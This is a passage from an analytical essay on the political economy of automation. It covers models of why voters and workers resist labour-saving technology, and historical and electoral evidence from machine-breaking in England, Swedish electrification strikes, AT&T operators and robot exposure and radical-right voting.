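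Ciccone also notes that if all voters are equally ignorant, they pass exactly the reforms that raise total income. If none of the 100 people in the first example knew whether their job was safe, each would expect to gain 0.2 and all would vote yes. A majority opposes the technology only because 40 people know they are safe, which leaves the other 60 with worse odds. By this logic, a technology that threatened everybody's job equally might meet less resistance than one that threatened 60% of jobs.

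Researchers could test the model by telling exposed workers how each of them is likely to fare. If uncertainty about their own jobs caused their opposition, those with good prospects should drop it. The model can't explain opposition from people who knew all along that they would gain.

Exposure alone is a poor guide to who expects to lose. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, which uses surveys and experiments from Western Europe, found that people in occupations more exposed to AI were less supportive of redistribution and of the left. Its explanation is that these workers may expect wage gains from AI that outweigh the threat to them. If so, they belong with the 40 safe voters in the example even though their jobs are exposed.

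### Why losers may not believe a promise of compensation

In the first example the winners gain 60 in total and the losers lose 40, so the winners could compensate the losers in full and still keep a third of a unit each. An exposed voter who trusted a promise of full compensation would expect to gain about 0.11 and would vote yes. But after the change the 60 winners are a majority and can vote to stop paying, a problem Fernandez and Rodrik raise themselves. An exposed voter should therefore vote yes only if she thinks the promise is at least 75% likely to be kept.

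Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), distinguish the profits that innovators earn from the gains and losses that other people experience because wages and prices change. They argue that, under plausible conditions, a government could tax some of the gains without discouraging production and use the money to compensate workers who would otherwise lose. Even if compensation is economically possible, whether a government would keep collecting the money and paying it out is a political question.

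Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, start from a related puzzle. If a group is strong enough to block a technology, why doesn't it let the technology in and tax the proceeds? Their answer is that the technology may cost the group its power to tax. In their model, a monopolist who controls the government faces a rival with better technology, and blocks the rival if

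$$(q - s)\,T + M - sZ > C$$

Here q is the monopolist's chance of staying in power if it blocks the rival, and s is its chance if it doesn't. T is what it can extract from citizens while in power, M is its profit if it keeps the market, Z is what it could collect by taxing the rival, and C is the cost of blocking.

Let T be 10, M be 4, Z be 6 and C be 1. If the monopolist has a 90% chance of staying in power whether or not it lets the rival in, the left-hand side is −1.4, so the monopolist lets the rival in and takes its income from taxes. If letting the rival in would cut that chance to 50%, the left-hand side is 5 and the monopolist blocks the rival, even though the technology is just as productive.

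Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why some European countries industrialised later than others. Landowners everywhere stood to lose from industrialisation, because growing cities drew workers off the land, which raised wages and lowered rents. Landowners in Russia and Austria-Hungary tried to stop it because they saw it as a threat to their rule, while those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and did not. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of railway and Germany 5,856 km, compared with 1,357 km in the Habsburg empire and 501 km in Russia. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and poorer countries would have built fewer railways in any case.

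In their later paper, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2002) make a prediction that is easier to disprove. They argue that elites block development only when they face little political competition and yet fear losing power. Firmly entrenched elites have no such fear, and elites who face strong competition would risk being replaced if they held the country back. Evidence that entrenched rulers, or rulers facing close elections, often blocked profitable technologies would count against the theory. A fair test would require historians to judge how secure the rulers were without looking at whether they blocked anything.

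The theory is about people who govern. People who lose economically and have no power, such as the Luddites who broke textile machines in England, may want to block a technology but can't. Most workers today fall between these two groups. A crane operator who can help shut down a port can demand part of its profits. Once machines run the port, a strike no longer stops it, so the employer has less reason to honour earlier promises. The operator may therefore be right to resist automation even if it comes with a pay rise, unless she has a contract that a court would enforce.

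A worker keeps her vote even if she loses her job, so she should worry more about employers breaking their promises than about an elected government doing so. If fear of broken promises drives resistance to automation, unions should resist less where the law or a stake in the company guarantees their members part of future income. If they resist just as much there, their resistance has another cause.

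### Automation as a choice between wages and capital income

People can also oppose automation when they know exactly how it will affect them. In the model in Jacobs and Zamparelli (2025), *Towards a Political Economy of Automation*, voters choose the amount of automation. Automation affects productivity and lowers the labour share, so a household's preferred amount depends on how its income is split between wages and capital. In a democracy, the voter with the median preference is decisive. Because wealth is more concentrated than labour income, this voter owns relatively little capital and wants less automation than the output-maximising amount, which competitive firms would choose if left to themselves. If votes were proportional to wealth, the decisive voter would be rich and might choose more than that amount.

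A related model by Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, allows a worked example. In its simplest version, output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{K}{I}\right)^{I}\left(\frac{L}{1-I}\right)^{1-I}$$

where K is capital, L is labour and I is the fraction of tasks that machines do, which in this version is also the capital share. With K = 40 and L = 60, output is highest at I = 0.4, where the labour share is 60% and output is 100. Suppose that every household earns the same wage and that they differ only in how much capital they own. Differentiating a household's income with respect to I then gives the amount of automation it prefers. The table scales incomes so that the average is 100 when output is highest.

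| Capital owned, relative to the average | Preferred labour share | Average income at that share | Own income at that share | Own income at maximum output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83% | 88 | 73 | 60 |
| One-fifth | 80% | 92 | 77 | 68 |
| Average | 60% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five times | 33% | 87 | 317 | 260 |

The second row roughly describes the middle American family. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, median family wealth was about $193,000 and mean wealth about $1.06 million, so the median was 18% of the mean. A household with a fifth of the average capital would accept an 8% loss of the country's output to raise its own income by 13%. A household with five times the average would accept an even larger loss to move automation in the opposite direction.

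Jacobs and Zamparelli find that greater wealth concentration makes both problems worse, because democracies then automate less and governments of the rich automate more. When they fit their model to American data, the political system has a large effect on the labour share. They also find that under plausible conditions free markets automate more than is best for social welfare, so a democracy's choice to give up some output is not necessarily a mistake.

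It is less clear why the middle voter would restrict automation instead of taxing capital income. In the example, a 27% tax on capital income, shared out equally, would leave the household in the second row as well off at maximum output as under its preferred restrictions. A higher tax would leave the household better off if owners didn't respond by investing less. Voters should therefore prefer restrictions only if they think such a tax would do too much damage or that a later government would abolish it, which is the commitment problem again.

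The opposition in this example also depends on falling wages. As the labour share falls from 83% to 60%, average income rises from 88 to 100, but the average wage falls from 73 to 60. If automation raises average wages, as Autor and Kausik estimate, even a household that owns no capital and earns the average wage should want more automation. In this model, workers whose pay is rising and who expect it to keep rising have no reason to object, however much richer the owners become. *What is Work For?* (2026) notes that standard political models assume voters respond mainly to material incentives. These models leave out resentment and the value people place on their work.

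The theory predicts that, among people with similar jobs and pay, those who own more shares will be more favourable to automation. It also predicts that democracies with more concentrated wealth will restrict automation more. The United States fits the second prediction poorly, because its wealth is very concentrated but it has few laws that stop firms from automating jobs. The reason may be that rich Americans have more than their share of political influence, but unless someone measures that influence separately, this explanation lets the theory fit any amount of automation.

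### Revolt when owners gain faster than workers

Acemoglu and colleagues built their model to study uprisings. Workers decide whether to join a revolt without knowing how many others will join, and a revolt that succeeds confiscates the owners' capital. Leaving aside the other costs of taking part, the existing order survives with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{\beta}\times\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{capital income per worker}}$$

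where β measures how strongly the prize attracts workers. A higher wage gives them more to lose by revolting, and a higher capital income gives them more to win.

In the first section's example, the wage rose from 60 to 75 while capital income per worker rose from 40 to 75, so the ratio of wages to capital income fell from 1.5 to 1. If the existing order had a 90% chance of surviving before, it has a 60% chance afterwards. Workers earn 25% more, but the chance of a successful revolt rises from 10% to 40%. This could explain why people resist when pay is rising, but it follows from Acemoglu and colleagues' assumption that the benefit of joining a successful revolt grows in proportion to owners' income.

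In the model, a government that serves the owners can respond by limiting automation, redistributing income or repressing workers. If it can only limit automation, it chooses the level of automation that maximises wages. This is because it seeks to maximise the probability of survival multiplied by capital income, and capital income cancels out because it is also in the denominator of that probability. Redistribution lets the government permit more automation, and repression lets it permit more still. Repression costs a fixed fraction of output, while the cost of redistribution grows with automation. The government therefore turns to repression as capital accumulates, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak.

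Tucker (2013), in *Leave it to losers*, complained that Acemoglu's earlier models "appear to point in every direction at once", since some explain history by the accommodation of political losers and others by revolution. The new model is open to a similar complaint, because welfare spending, repression and limits on automation are all possible outcomes. But it firmly predicts that unrest will rise when owners' incomes grow faster than wages, even if wages are also growing. The model would be wrong if unrest rose only when pay fell or food prices rose, regardless of profits. Most of the countries with the most capital spend heavily on welfare, which the model can explain only if the threat of revolt in those countries is weak or repression there is very costly.

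### Buying political influence

In *A theory of redistributive conflict for the age of automation* (Balcázar 2025), a firm and its workers each divide their resources between production and politics, which includes lobbying, donations, voting and union activity. How much each side puts into politics determines how they split the output. In the standard version, if workers put in $r_w$ and the firm puts in $r_k$, the workers receive the fraction $r_w/(r_w+r_k)$ of the output.

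Suppose a firm and its workers divide output in proportion to the resources each puts into politics. If the firm puts in 3 units, the workers put in 2 and output is 100, the workers get 40. If the workers raise their contribution to 3 units, they work less and output falls to 90, but they get half, or 45. Only the value of the work they give up limits their political activity. Automation that replaces workers reduces that value, so they should become more active. Workers whom machines make more productive should become less active. The firm starts with more resources and still puts more into politics than the workers when they organise, so it keeps the larger share of output.

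Balcázar predicts that AI will push mid-skilled workers such as coders and writers into politics by making their skills less valuable. He represents this loss of skill by raising a parameter, α. The elasticity of substitution in his production function is 1/α, so a higher α makes machines worse substitutes for workers, although he describes it as making them better ones. His result that robots and other capital equipment also make workers more politically active comes from changing a different parameter.

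Balcázar cites the 2023 strikes in Hollywood and the American car industry as signs that automation is mobilising workers, but research on voting suggests that it can also discourage them from taking part in politics. IFOW's *Automation, digitalisation and artificial intelligence in the workplace*, from a British research institute, reports that people who actually lose their jobs to technology are more likely to abstain from elections. The political scientist Valentina González-Rostani argues that economic uncertainty can make people feel that they don't matter politically. An unemployed worker gives up less by spending a day on politics, but may also have less money, fewer colleagues to organise with and less hope of winning. Balcázar counts union work and donations as well as votes, so lower turnout would refute him only if displaced workers also withdrew from the other two.

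### The comparison with oil states

Autor and Kausik are optimistic about wages, but they worry about democracy if workers own little of the capital. They compare the danger to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to develop badly. Monarchs or small groups of state-backed oligarchs often control such countries, which typically have low labour shares, high wealth inequality and poor records on democratic freedom. A common explanation is that a ruler who lives off oil doesn't need his citizens' taxes or much of their labour, so he has little reason to give them a say. If most of a country's income came from machines, its government and the machines' owners might need workers just as little.

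The evidence for the resource curse is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found less democracy in those that depended more on oil exports. But countries with oil differ from countries without it in many other ways. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) instead followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they came to rely more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil did begin to hold back democracy from around 1980, after governments in developing countries had taken control of oil income from foreign companies.

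If Andersen and Ross are right, the comparison between oil states and automation is weaker than it looks, because private companies own most of the machines and software in rich countries, so governments there still have to tax somebody to raise revenue. Many oil states also had no established democracy when the oil money arrived, whereas automation is spreading in countries that already have elections, independent courts and unions. Norway, which Autor and Kausik give as a counterexample, was a democracy long before it found oil. An oil exporter can also sell nearly all its oil abroad, while many automated firms depend on customers at home who need incomes.

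The comparison with the resource curse would fit better in an economy where labour received a small fraction of income and the state owned the machines or depended on a few companies that did. It implies that governments would pay less attention to ordinary voters as their revenue shifted from taxes on wages to income from capital. If governments in countries where the labour share has fallen far remain as responsive to voters as those in similar countries where it has not, there is little reason to expect automation to have a similar effect.

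## Machines, wages and protest in the historical record

Machines can lead to conflict in two ways. Workers whose jobs are disappearing may fight to protect their livelihood, as England's machine-breakers did in the early nineteenth century. Workers whose labour is in growing demand may use their bargaining power to claim a larger share of what the machines produce, as Swedish industrial workers did a century later and as some unions have done in recent strikes over AI profits. Rising pay should calm conflicts over livelihoods, but not necessarily those over shares.

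The supply of other jobs helps to distinguish people defending a livelihood from people claiming a larger share. When jobs are plentiful nearby, the first group should protest less because they can find other work, while the second should protest more because their employer can't easily replace them.

### England's long wage pause

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46%, but the average real wage rose by only 12%. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, whose *The Condition of the Working Class in England* (1845) described the poverty of workers in a country growing rich. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by another 90% and the average real wage by 123%. Based on Allen's annual growth rates, the pause was worst between 1800 and 1830, when most of the machine-breaking took place.

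| Growth per year | Output per worker | Real wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

If wages rise by 12% while output per worker rises by 46%, the labour share falls by almost a quarter (1.12 divided by 1.46 is 0.77). Allen's series for the labour share falls a little less, from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half in the mid-nineteenth. Capital's share rose from 20% to over 40%, with part of the gain coming from landowners' share, and the rate of profit rose from about 10% to over 20%.

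Allen's explanation is that new technology made workers more productive faster than the country could build mills, machines and houses for them. He assumes that producers could not easily replace capital with labour, so σ was below one. In a simple production function with constant σ,

$$\frac{\text{capital share}}{\text{labour share}} = c\left(\frac{K}{AL}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

where K is capital, L is the number of workers, A is the factor by which technology multiplies each worker's labour, and c is a constant. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1. A 20% rise in A with no extra capital per worker then raises capital's income by 20% relative to labour's. But capitalists saved part of their growing profits and invested them, so capital eventually caught up and wages began to rise with output.

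Allen simulated the economy with a more flexible function. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, inequality didn't rise. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because investors no longer had to equip so many additional workers. In this account, new technology held back wages only in combination with a population boom. The model treats all technical progress alike, so it can't show how much of the pause came from machines taking over people's tasks.

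Some economic historians doubt that there was a pause in wage growth. Gregory Clark estimated that wages grew faster and output more slowly than in the standard figures, which would mean that workers gained most from the industrial revolution. Allen replies that Clark's output figures rely on rents for newly let property, which rose above average rents during wartime inflation. He adds that even Clark's wage series shows a milder pause.

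Other critics measure pay differently. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, in *Unreal Wages?* (2019), used the earnings of men hired by the year instead of multiplying day wages by an assumed number of working days, as earlier researchers had. On their figures, most of the gap between earnings and output disappears. But if workers kept up only by working more days, their daily pay still lagged. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the labour share changed little, because wages adjusted for the prices of the goods workers produced roughly kept pace with productivity. Workers' purchasing power lagged because the goods they bought became more expensive relative to the goods they made, a problem that also affects the recent American figures.

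### Weavers and Luddites

These disputes are about the average wage. Nobody doubts that the handloom weavers, who wove cloth by hand, often at home, were ruined.

The weavers had at first gained from machines. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century, and demand for weavers soared, a clear case of the productivity effect. Eric Hobsbawm, in *The Age of Revolution* (1962), put the average weekly wage of a weaver in Bolton, Lancashire, at 33 shillings in 1795, 14 in 1815 and less than 6 by about 1830. Power looms can explain only the later part of that fall. In 1813 Britain had about 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. By 1833 it had about 100,000 power looms. The earlier fall had more to do with war, which disrupted exports, and with the many newcomers who had taken up weaving in the good years because it was easy to learn.

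Weavers asked Parliament for a minimum wage and went on strike when it refused in 1808. In the slump of 1826, crowds in Lancashire destroyed about a thousand power looms within a few days.

The Luddites, who broke textile machines between 1811 and 1816, had different grievances in different regions. In Yorkshire, skilled men who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth attacked machines that could do their job. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used power looms. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement began, knitters smashed a type of frame that their trade had used for two centuries. They objected to employers who cut piece rates, hired untrained workers and made shoddy stockings, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid the accepted rates. Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Machine-breaking is therefore weak evidence that workers opposed the technology.

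The Luddites also faced high food prices and a trade blockade. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth suggest that the riots had many causes besides mechanisation. The government sent about 12,000 troops, made frame-breaking punishable by death and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Few working men could vote, so they had little hope of stopping the machines through Parliament.

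### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

There is better evidence about the Swing riots, which began in Kent in August 1830. They were named after "Captain Swing", the made-up name signed on threatening letters to farmers. The riots were the largest wave of unrest in English history, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, machine-breaking and other disorder in 45 counties. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone.

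Labourers threshed grain by hand, using flails to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and farmers could use women and boys to operate it. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, found that unemployment was similar across parishes in summer but rose more by winter in those with machines.

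Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. Across the 9,674 parishes they compared, riots broke out in 26.1% of those with a recorded machine and 13.6% of the others.

That comparison could understate the effect of machines if farmers avoided buying them where they expected trouble. It could also overstate the effect if something else, such as farm size, encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrument, meaning a factor that affected where machines went but should have had no other influence on riots. Early machines could thresh only wheat profitably, and wheat was hard to grow on Britain's heavy clay soils. A parish entirely on heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as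 a parish with no heavy soil.

Going from no heavy soil to all heavy soil lowered the number of riots by about 0.21 per parish and the number of recorded machines by about 0.033. The instrumental estimate divides the first effect by the second, which gives roughly 6.5 extra riots for every extra machine, whereas the simple comparison gives fewer than 0.4.

Missing records probably account for most of the estimated effect of 6.5 riots per machine, which sounds implausibly large when the average parish had 0.3 riots. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines (11%) had advertisements that mentioned one. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, each recorded machine represents nine real ones, and the effect of a real machine was about 0.7 riots, still more than twice the parish average.

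The estimate is also valid only if wheat-growing areas were not more prone to riots for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth found that soil type was unrelated to population density, occupations, poor relief or earlier unrest. The check on earlier unrest is weak, however, because they found only 610 cases of arson and 69 attacks on machines nationwide between 1758 and 1829. Wheat farming might have made labourers more dependent on winter work even without machines, so a bad winter could have hit them harder.

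Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the association between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the farther half, presumably because labourers could leave for the towns. The association was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both results as suggestive because the instrument was too weak to use within these smaller groups. Both results are what we would expect if the rioters were defending a livelihood.

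Besides objecting to machines, many of the rioting crowds demanded higher wages, better poor relief or lower tithes. The harvest had been poor, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived that summer. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots resembled a wildfire, in that someone will always throw a match but "the forest has to be dry" for a fire to start.

The courts passed 252 death sentences, most of which the government commuted. A 2017 draft of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers in riot areas adopted new technology more slowly for decades afterwards. The published article omits this result, which is therefore only weak evidence that the rioters got what they wanted. The riots may have had more effect on politics. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck, in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), found that places exposed to the riots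 elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before Parliament extended the vote.

### Electrification and strikes in Sweden

Sweden had no coal of its own and turned early to hydroelectric power. The share of its parishes connected to the electricity grid rose from less than 5% in 1906 to more than 40% by 1916. During the same years, Sweden became one of the most strike-prone countries in the industrial world. In *More Power to the People*, Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021) asked whether electricity had contributed to the strikes.

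Thriving industrial towns might have got electricity first and also had more strikes, so Molinder and colleagues used the location of waterfalls to separate the effect of electricity from that of prosperity. The Swedish state built two large power plants at waterfalls, Olidan in the west and Älvkarleby in the east, and planned from the start to link them. Parishes between the two got early access to the grid because of their location. The study covers 2,470 parishes (2,487 in earlier drafts), of which 192 were on this line. It compares changes in strikes in those 192 parishes with changes elsewhere, allowing for permanent differences between parishes and separate trends in each county. Before the parishes on the line got power, strikes had not been rising faster there than elsewhere.

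After connection, strikes rose by about 11% and the number of strikers by about 42%, but the 11% understates the rise in strikes. Most parishes had no strikes, and zero has no logarithm, so Molinder and colleagues added one to each parish's count before taking logarithms. The 11% therefore applies to the count plus one. In a parish with 0.3 strikes in a four-year period, about the average, that sum rose from 1.3 to about 1.44, so strikes rose by 0.14, or nearly half.

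Molinder and colleagues distinguished offensive strikes, which sought better terms such as higher wages, from defensive strikes, which resisted worse terms such as wage cuts or layoffs. Offensive strikes rose by almost 10% and defensive strikes by about 3%. Workers rarely mentioned machines. Only two of the roughly 5,650 strikes between 1891 and 1920 openly aimed to block a new technology (the total is from Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo's 2019 working paper).

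Most of the additional strikes were therefore offensive, but so were most strikes in Sweden. The working paper's figures for 1906 to 1920 imply five to six offensive strikes for every defensive one. Among the additional strikes that followed electrification, the ratio was a little over three to one. The estimates are too imprecise to show that electrification raised the share of defensive strikes, but they provide no evidence that it lowered it.

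Inflation also blurs the distinction. Swedish prices more than doubled between 1914 and 1920, and over 40% of the strikes in the data took place in the last five years of that period. A worker who struck in 1918 for a raise that would only restore her wage's earlier buying power was resisting a loss, but her strike appears in the data as offensive.

In connected parishes the labour force grew by about 11%, and the share of people in farming fell by 2.3 percentage points. Medium-skilled jobs expanded most. Strikes increased in industry and services, where employers were hiring, and only in parishes that were already fairly industrial. Farm workers did not strike significantly more, even though electric motors were taking over threshing, the same work that English labourers had rioted to keep in 1830. Some farm workers could move to the new industrial jobs. They were also badly organised, with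 no lasting national union until 1918, while about half of all metalworkers had belonged to a union since 1900. The lack of a significant increase in farm strikes therefore does not prove that farm workers were content.

Electricity could have strengthened industrial workers in two ways. As the labour force grew, employers had more trouble replacing strikers. A factory with expensive electrical machinery also loses more money each day it stands idle, as Molinder and colleagues point out in an article for the economics research site VoxEU.

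The Swedish results fit poorly with Balcázar's prediction that workers become less active in politics and unions when machines make them more productive. A strike costs the employer more when workers are more productive, and in Sweden this seems to have mattered more than the pay strikers gave up. The results don't show that workers struck because owners were getting richer, though. Molinder and colleagues had no parish-level figures for profits or wages, and strikers might have asked for more simply because they expected to get it.

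### Telephone operators

In 1920 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, was the country's largest employer. About half of its workers were operators, nearly all of them women, who connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next two decades the company installed dial telephones, which let callers connect themselves, for 60% of its customers. Each exchange's change to dial service, called a cutover, took only a few minutes. Unlike electricity, dial service replaced one well-defined job.

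Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, compared American cities that adopted dial telephone service at different times. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. Women usually changed their surname when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace more than 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhoods.

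Women who already worked as operators did badly. Ten years later, those in converted cities were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone company operators, a fall of about a third. Operators over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Those with jobs worked in occupations that paid about 5% less, on average, than they could otherwise have expected. A government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities found that 51 had new jobs a year later, but many had been out of work for a while and earned less than before.

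Younger women fared much better. The number of young operators fell by 50% to 80% after a cutover, yet the share of young women in work didn't fall. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and more became waitresses. The 95% confidence interval only just includes a fall in employment as large as the number of operator jobs lost. Young women also ended up in occupations that paid about 1% less on average. Still, most seem to have found other work, as Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect would predict. The adjustment worked less well in manufacturing cities and during the Depression.

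There is little sign of organised resistance to the dial telephone, but the evidence is thin because Feigenbaum and Gross did not set out to measure protest. In one well-known objection from customers, the US Senate voted in 1930 to remove dial telephones from its offices because senators disliked doing the operator's work. *Labor Unions and Telephone Operators*, a review of books about telephone unions on the Solidarities blog, concludes that the union that organised the industry from the late 1930s never challenged management's use of technology.

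The operators had struck over pay in April 1919, shutting down New England's telephones and winning a raise and a guarantee of their right to organise. According to Mass Moments' *April 20, 1919*, a local history page, the strike convinced the company that it had to depend less on operators. If so, their bargaining power contributed to the loss of their jobs. But AT&T's engineers had already recommended automatic switching for large cities in 1917, because manual switchboards could not cope with a growing network. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities whose operators had a union by 1920 were about 9 percentage points more likely to switch to dial by 1940. Past strikes made no clear difference, and city size mattered far more than either.

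Several things may have kept the operators quiet. Company unions, which employers control, had replaced their independent unions by the early 1920s. Up to 40% of operators left every year, so the company could shrink its workforce largely by not hiring. Many who lost a chance at the job were still at school when it disappeared, and had no reason to think of themselves as victims of automation. The telephone companies also asked local businesses to find work for displaced operators. We can't tell from these studies which factor mattered most, or whether operators complained in ways that nobody wrote down.

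### From local comparisons to national unrest

Court records, newspapers and strike statistics document public acts much better than motives. A labourer who moved to Manchester without protesting does not appear in the riot data, and Swedish officials did not record violence in their strike statistics. The stated cause of a strike is usually the demand that workers thought they could win. Workers who resented a machine but knew it would stay may have asked for higher pay instead of its removal.

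Comparing places avoids part of this problem, because researchers can see whether unrest followed machines without asking people why they protested. But they can't tell from such comparisons how much unrest a country would have had without the machines. Only about 5% of English parishes had a recorded threshing machine. If those parishes had had riots only as often as the rest, the share of parishes with a riot would have fallen from about 14.3% to 13.6%. Many other machines went unrecorded, and they must have added to the effect, perhaps greatly. Riots also spread from village to village, so a machine in one parish could lead to a riot in another that had none, and a comparison between the two would miss that effect.

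Places with more jobs nearby had less unrest in England but more strikes in Sweden. We would expect this if English labourers were defending a livelihood and Swedish workers were claiming a larger share. But political institutions may explain part of the difference, because Swedish workers had strong unions and English farm labourers had almost none. None of these studies measured how fast owners' incomes grew in each place, so they can't test whether workers whose own pay was rising protested because owners were gaining more.

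## Voting studies of workers and regions exposed to robots

Economists and political scientists have used election results to study whether people exposed to automation vote differently. These results cover every district, including those without riots or strikes. In western Europe, the radical right, meaning nationalist parties hostile to immigration such as the National Front in France and the League in Italy, did better where industries adopted more robots. In the United States, places more exposed to robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. In Britain, however, workers whose pay rose as their industries invested in computers and software became more supportive of the party in power.

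Votes are an imprecise measure of backlash against automation. Trump barely mentioned technology in his 2016 campaign, and many people vote for the radical right for reasons unrelated to machines. If a man loses his job to a robot and then votes for a party that blames immigrants, automation has affected the election even though he hasn't resisted it.

### How researchers measure exposure to robots

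The International Federation of Robotics counts industrial robots by country and industry, but not by town. Researchers therefore estimate a region's exposure from the jobs its people held before robots spread:

$$\text{exposure}_r = \sum_j \frac{L_{rj}}{L_r} \times \frac{\Delta R_j}{L_j}$$

The first fraction is the share of region r's workers employed in industry j. The second is the number of robots that industry j later added nationwide, divided by the industry's workforce. Suppose carmakers add 10 robots per thousand workers and other industries add none. A region with 20% of its workers in the car industry has an exposure of 2 robots per thousand workers, and a region with 5% has 0.5. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines local shares with industry-wide shifts.

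Firms might also install robots in places where politics was already changing. They buy more robots in good times, when voters may be more willing to support mainstream parties, and strong unions could affect both wages and votes. Researchers therefore use robot adoption in the same industry abroad as an instrument. If carmakers across Europe install robots at the same time, the cause is more likely to be better robots than conditions in any one French region.

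### Western Europe, 1993 to 2016

Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, applied this design to 83 parliamentary elections in 14 countries. They compared districts in the same country and the same election, which rules out national recessions and scandals as explanations. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, about 22 more robots per 100,000 workers over two years, raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points. Its average share was 5.7%. Without the instrument, the estimate was about 0.8 points.

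Lost jobs alone can hardly account for 1.8 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot in an American local labour market reduced employment by about six workers. At that rate, 22 robots would eliminate about 130 jobs per 100,000 workers, whereas 1.8 points is 1,800 votes per 100,000 cast. Regions that added many robots in two years had often been adding them for much longer, so the 1.8 points may include the effect of earlier job losses. If they don't, either many people who kept their jobs changed their vote, or the regions differed in some way that the study missed.

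Anelli and colleagues also studied about 100,000 individuals in the European Social Survey, who reported how they had voted between 1999 and 2015. A person's current job can be a misleading guide to exposure. A car worker who lost his job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would appear to be barely exposed. They therefore used job patterns from the early 1990s to predict which occupations someone of the same age, sex, education and region would have had:

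$$\text{exposure}_i = \text{growth in robots} \times \sum_j \Pr(\text{occupation } j)\,\theta_j$$

Exposure combines national growth in robots with θ, a measure of how easily machines can do the work of each occupation. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. When θ was instead based on workers' own views of whether technology would destroy jobs, the increase was 1.3 points. More exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, more likely to expect unemployment and less satisfied with democracy.

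These individual-level estimates have a serious weakness. National growth in robots is the same for everyone in a given country and election, so their exposure differs only by age, sex, education and region. Less educated men might vote for the radical right more often even in a country without robots. The main regressions in the 2019 version do not control for education or sex, and the instrument doesn't help, because it replaces only the national growth figure. It would be more convincing to show that the gap between vulnerable and less vulnerable people widened where robots spread faster.

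Anelli and colleagues partly address this by controlling for occupational class, basic values and attitudes to gay rights, which reduces the estimate by about a quarter. The published article, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), studied 13 countries and found that the effect remained after controlling for nativism, status threat, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. These controls may remove too much of the effect, since losing a good job could itself make someone more hostile to immigrants.

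### The American election of 2016

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, measured the rise in exposure to robots between 2011 and 2015 in 722 American labour markets. They compared the change in the Republican vote between 2012 and 2016 across 3,108 counties. Among counties in the same state, an extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a Republican gain of 0.5 percentage points, after controlling for education, race, manufacturing, routine jobs and Chinese imports. The estimate rose to 1.3 points when they used industries' locations in 1980 as an instrument.

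That instrument still relies on how many robots American industries bought. Frey and colleagues also tried European robot adoption as an instrument, but with all the controls included, it predicted American exposure so poorly that the result is useless. Its F-statistic, a measure of an instrument's strength, was 1.0, when economists usually want at least 10. The estimate was 6.8 points, with a standard error of 5.9.

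Frey and colleagues used the 1.3 figure to calculate that if exposure had risen 95% less, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency. This conclusion depends on Pennsylvania, because Trump could have lost the other two states and still won with 280 electoral votes. In the calculation, Clinton wins Pennsylvania by 0.01% of the vote, or about 600 votes. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.3 estimate runs from about 0.6 to 2.1, and any value even slightly below 1.3 leaves Trump president. With the 0.5 figure, only Michigan switches to Clinton.

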